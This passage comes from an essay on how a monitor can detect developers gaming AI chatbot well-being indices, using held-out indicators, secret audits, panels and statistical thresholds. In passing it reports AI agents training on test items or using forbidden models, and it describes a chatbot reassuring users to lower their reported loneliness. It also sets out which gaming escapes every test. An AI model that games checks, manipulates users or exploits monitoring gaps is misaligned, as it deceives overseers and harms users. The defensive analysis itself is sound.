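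That combination isn't proof of gaming, because a recession or a school closure could also have hurt the partners. Switching the suspected feature off for a random group distinguishes gaming from these outside causes, as long as the monitor also surveys the partners and asks about dimensions that aren't on the dashboard.

The monitor must first notice the harm, and it can't ask everyone about everything. Suppose it has a list of 12 extra dimensions and asks about three of them each quarter. If it drew the three at random each time, any given dimension would have a 32% chance of being missed for a whole year. If it works through the list in a secret random order, every dimension comes up once a year and the developer doesn't know when.

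Withholding data achieves something similar by hiding a whole group or period. A company might fail to report figures for teenagers, citing privacy, or base its report on so few people that nobody can contradict it. The second method is one of several that Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, tried out in a simulation of a company that reports to an auditor every six months for six years. The auditor flags a reported share p, based on n people, if it differs from the truth by more than

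1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a share near 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 people and 9.8 points with 100. A company that overstates its result by 5 points is therefore caught with the larger sample but not the smaller one. When the auditor also flagged any report based on fewer than 500 people, it caught the company at the first audit. But Burnat and Davidson note that this rule would also flag a company whose group really is that small. An AI monitor could let developers register small groups in advance and survey those groups itself.

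Late reports are harder to interpret. The simulated company that always submitted year-old figures went undetected for about six rounds on average, because its results rose and fell and the old figures were often close to the current ones. If a product is steadily getting worse, old figures always make it look better than it is. A useful check is whether a developer's late reports are worse than its punctual ones, since technical faults should delay good and bad news equally.

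Missing records can also cause an otherwise reliable test to miss gaming. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents whose task was to train other models. Auditors had found 11 cases in which an agent trained on test items or used a forbidden model, and the check flagged 10. It missed the other because the records didn't include the script that prepared the training data. A monitor should therefore treat an incomplete record as a reason to investigate, even if everything in it looks fine.

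### Thresholds and definitions

Suppose cities renew contracts only for chatbots with an index of at least 0.60, and over several years 40 results fall within 0.01 of that line. Without gaming, about half should be on each side. If 30 are above the line and 10 below, chance is an unlikely explanation, since 30 or more would land above it by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

Developers that really improve their products until they pass and then stop will produce the same cluster of scores just above the threshold as developers that game the measure. To tell them apart, the monitor can compare products that barely passed with those that barely failed on a held-out indicator. If the first group does no better, the extra 0.01 probably did not reflect real improvement, although it takes many products to measure such a small difference. With one chatbot and four results a year, nobody could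 see the cluster at all. Removing the threshold is easier than policing it, and the city could do so by making renewal depend gradually on the evidence, so that a score of 0.60 helps a product hardly more than 0.59.

Lobbying over definitions usually happens in the open. A developer might argue that time spent chatting with an assistant is free time, or that messages an assistant sends to a user's friend count as contact. Applying the old and new definitions to the same data shows how much each developer gains from the change. A change that benefits a developer may still be right, because people's habits change and the developer may be the first to know.

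A company can considerably improve its reported result by choosing among reasonable definitions. One of Burnat and Davidson's simulated companies calculated five defensible estimates of its result, each typically off by 4 percentage points, and reported the highest, which inflated its figures by about 4.5 points. The choice of sources can also change a real ranking. On ImpactBench, only 0.2 points separate GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on desirable behaviour, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that leaving out either the Stanford list of chatbot harms or the child-safety benchmark KORA would reverse their order. A company in that position could gain a place by persuading the organisers that one source was flawed, and it might be right. No statistical test can settle whether it is, which is another reason for the organisers to make such decisions before they see how each product would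 fare.

### How a held-out indicator works

Held-out indicators, which developers don't see in advance, are useful against several forms of gaming. A real improvement in a dimension of well-being tends to raise every good measure of it, while gaming may raise only one.

Suppose the published indicator asks how often people feel lonely, and the held-out one uses a diary to count meetings with friends. Both are in standard deviations, with higher scores for better results, and they correlate at 0.6. The monitor asks both of 2,000 people in one year and of 2,000 new people the next. The smallest divergence between the two indicators that it can detect with 80% power at the 5% level is

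(1.96 + 0.84) × √(4 × (1 − r) / n)

where r is the correlation and n the number of people in each wave. The difference between one person's two scores has a variance of 2 × (1 − r), here 0.8, and comparing two waves doubles it. The result is 2.8 × √(4 × 0.4 / 2,000) = 0.079, or about 0.08 standard deviations. If the published indicator rises by 0.15 and the held-out one by only 0.02, the monitor will very probably notice. Putting the two questions to separate groups of 2,000 would raise the detectable divergence to 0.125. For a survey of only 500 displaced workers, it would be 0.16 even if everyone answered both.

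Scores on the published question can rise more than scores on the held-out one without gaming if the published question responds more strongly to real change. For example, a real improvement might raise scores by 0.36 on the published question and 0.27 on the held-out one, a gap of 0.09. The monitor can learn the ratio between the two rises beforehand by asking both questions in trials of something unrelated to AI, such as a scheme that introduces lonely people to each other.

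The answers may also drift apart for everyone, perhaps because a word has changed its meaning. Suppose the indicators diverge by 0.15 among users and by 0.04 among the same number of comparable non-users. The difference is 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.19. Opoku and Banahene deal with a similar uncertainty by showing how their conclusion changes if the innocent gap differs slightly between the control questions and the real ones. Here, the evidence of gaming would disappear if innocent causes could add 0.03 more to the divergence among users than among non-users.

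The held-out indicator also has to differ enough from the published question. Their maths experiment suggests that a reworded version would be a poor choice, since most of a trick's effect might carry over to it. Suppose 76% of the effect carries over and the two wordings correlate at 0.8. With 2,000 people per wave, the monitor could then detect only tricks that raise the published score by at least 0.23. A diary that correlates with the published question at only 0.3 makes the comparison noisier, but if the trick doesn't affect the diary at all, the monitor could detect a rise of 0.105. A less similar indicator is therefore better here, as long as it still measures the same part of life.

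A held-out indicator becomes less useful once its results are disclosed, because a developer that learns it failed on meetings with friends knows what to work on. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) lists several techniques for limiting what people learn from hidden tests, including leaderboards that release new scores only in steps. A monitor could rotate its held-out indicators, but each must stay hidden for at least two survey waves, because the test compares one wave with another. The monitor also has to start collecting this data early, because it can't go back two years to ask people how lonely they are, whereas researchers could put new TruthfulQA questions to existing models.

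### From suspicion to proof

Even a good test will flag some honest developers' results as gaming. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 comparisons between published and held-out indicators, and 50 of the published results are inflated by 0.08. The test catches 40 of these. It also flags about 24 of the 950 honest results, because chance alone makes the published indicator high enough to be flagged 2.5% of the time. More than a third of the 64 flagged results would therefore be honest.

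Repeating the comparison with new people would catch 32 of the 40 again and fewer than one of the 24. The people need to be new. According to *Excess Separability*, selecting cases and measuring them with the same data creates apparent inflation even where there is none, because extreme results are partly luck. But a second sample removes only false alarms caused by chance, not those caused by an unsuitable question.

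Making the alarm stricter also delays detection. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, an honest company with ordinary sampling errors set off the usual alarm in about 5% of audits. A stricter version kept the chance of any false alarm over the whole series to at most 6.5%, but took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch the company that reported the best of five estimates.

*What is essential is visible to the eye* (2023) describes how Italy's national school testing agency penalizes classes on suspicion of cheating alone. The agency estimates the probability that each class cheated. Above 50%, it leaves the class out of the school's average. Below 50%, it multiplies the class's score by one minus the probability, so a class with 70 points and a 20% probability of cheating gets 56. The reduction is meant to deter cheating, not to estimate what pupils would have scored honestly. It is usually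 small, since 90% of grade 5 pupils are in classes with a probability below 7%, but many honest classes still lose a few points. A well-being monitor would do better to leave a suspicious score unchanged and publish a warning next to it.

A warning about gaming should be only as strong as the evidence for it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes between an opportunity to cheat, an unexplained difference in scores, and a confirmed incident. In its own tests, models did better on the benchmark than on matched controls, but the differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion. A monitor could likewise report that a developer chose the survey dates, that the two indicators diverged, or that an inspector found altered records, and treat only the last as confirmed gaming.

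### Panels, audits and penalties

Collecting the data independently is probably the most valuable defence, because the developer then doesn't control when the survey runs, how people are invited or who is recruited. The developer can still design the product around the questions, and the monitor may still need the developer's list of users to draw a sample. The monitor can check that list by asking a random sample of the population which chatbots they use and seeing whether the developer's users among them are on the list.

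A fixed panel, which surveys the same people every year, prevents a developer from gaining by losing its unhappiest users. But if the developer finds out who the panel members are, it can give them a better product than everyone else. Linking their answers to usage logs could reveal who they are, so the monitor should request logs for perhaps 20,000 users when only 2,000 are in the panel. It should also survey new people every year, both to include recent users, whom the original panel lacks, and to detect special treatment, which would show up as a difference between panel members and newly surveyed people who have used the product for as long.

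Random audits work only if the dates are secret. One of Burnat and Davidson's simulated companies overstated its results by 5 points except when it expected an audit. When the company knew the dates of the four audits in twelve rounds, the auditor never caught it. When the dates were secret, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, on average after 1.3 rounds if it always overstated and after 2.1 if it tried to guess the dates. These results are optimistic because the simulated auditor knows the true result exactly, while a real one would have only another survey.

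Companies that cheat less often are harder to catch. With four secret audits in twelve rounds, a single false report has a one in three chance of being audited, while a company that files three has about a 75% chance of having at least one audited. If a false report is worth $1 million to the company, the fine would have to exceed $3 million to make a single attempt unprofitable on average.

Such fines should be for falsifying or withholding data, not for a low index, because a developer that can be fined for poor results has a reason to hide them. Regulators could respond to a bad result by starting a randomized trial, and base any penalty for harm on its findings. This would remove much of the motive for all nine forms of gaming, but also some of the motive to improve the product. Developers would still benefit from good publicity, which was enough to make AI developers enter many versions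 of a model on Chatbot Arena. They could also try to game the trial, but would find it harder to manipulate a comparison between random groups that somebody else runs.

### What should stay secret

Several of these defences depend on secrecy, which, like secret weights, conflicts with people's right to check what the monitor did with their answers. Openness also helps to catch mistakes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish their metrics, scenarios and transcripts, so outsiders can see why a model failed and dispute the verdict, but a developer can also use the same material to train its next model.

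Secret data can also protect a dishonest monitor. The World Bank's staff changed China's scores where outsiders couldn't see it. If a monitor could quietly raise or lower a chatbot's index with a hidden indicator, so could a government that wanted to attract the developer.

The monitor can be mostly transparent and still guard against gaming if it publishes the rules for its checks and keeps only the random selections secret. It could announce that there will be four audits in six years, that a tenth of the survey consists of held-out questions, and that the panel has 2,000 members, without revealing the audit dates, the held-out questions or the members' names. It would also publish the index's formula, its weights and every indicator that isn't held out. The held-out indicators would be used only to test whether the index is trustworthy. They would have no weight in it, so anyone could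 recalculate the index from the published data.

Most of the secret information can also be made public eventually. When the monitor retires a held-out question, it should publish the question with its results, including those that cleared a developer. An outside auditor could keep a sealed copy from the start, so that nobody could later replace an embarrassing question with a convenient one. Only the names of panel members would have to stay secret permanently. The public would still have to trust the auditor for a period, perhaps two years. That is a drawback, but the published figures would be less useful to the public if a developer knew every question.

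### What would escape every test

Small tricks can go undetected. In the earlier example, the monitor would have to survey about 5,000 people per wave instead of 2,000 to detect a one-off divergence of 0.05 standard deviations. If the developer repeated such a trick every year, the gains would add up to 0.20 standard deviations after four years. The monitor could then detect them easily, but only if it had kept one held-out indicator hidden throughout instead of rotating them all.

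Gaming is harder to tell from real improvement when it moves every indicator. A chatbot could keep telling users that their social lives are normal until they report less loneliness in both published and held-out surveys. Diaries or interviews with friends might show that the users see no more people than before. But some of them may really feel better, in which case it is unclear whether the developer gamed the measure or helped them.

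The fixed panel does not detect a developer shedding vulnerable users if the developer screens them out before they sign up. A developer that advertises only to contented people, or turns applicants away after a few questions about their mood, will have happy users from the first day. A survey of the whole population might show that distressed people rarely use the product, but not whether they would have been better off with it.

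Harm that has been moved goes undetected whenever it ends up somewhere nobody has thought to look. Rotating through 12 extra dimensions helps only if the harmed dimension is among them, and the open survey question suggested earlier helps only if people have noticed the harm themselves.

Lobbying is the hardest form of gaming to detect if it succeeds before the first survey, because there is no older definition to compare with and no jump in the scores. If developers had persuaded the monitor from the start to count an evening with a chatbot as social connection, both the published and held-out indicators could use that definition. The figures would then be accurate but measure the wrong thing, and the panel and the audits would find no problem.
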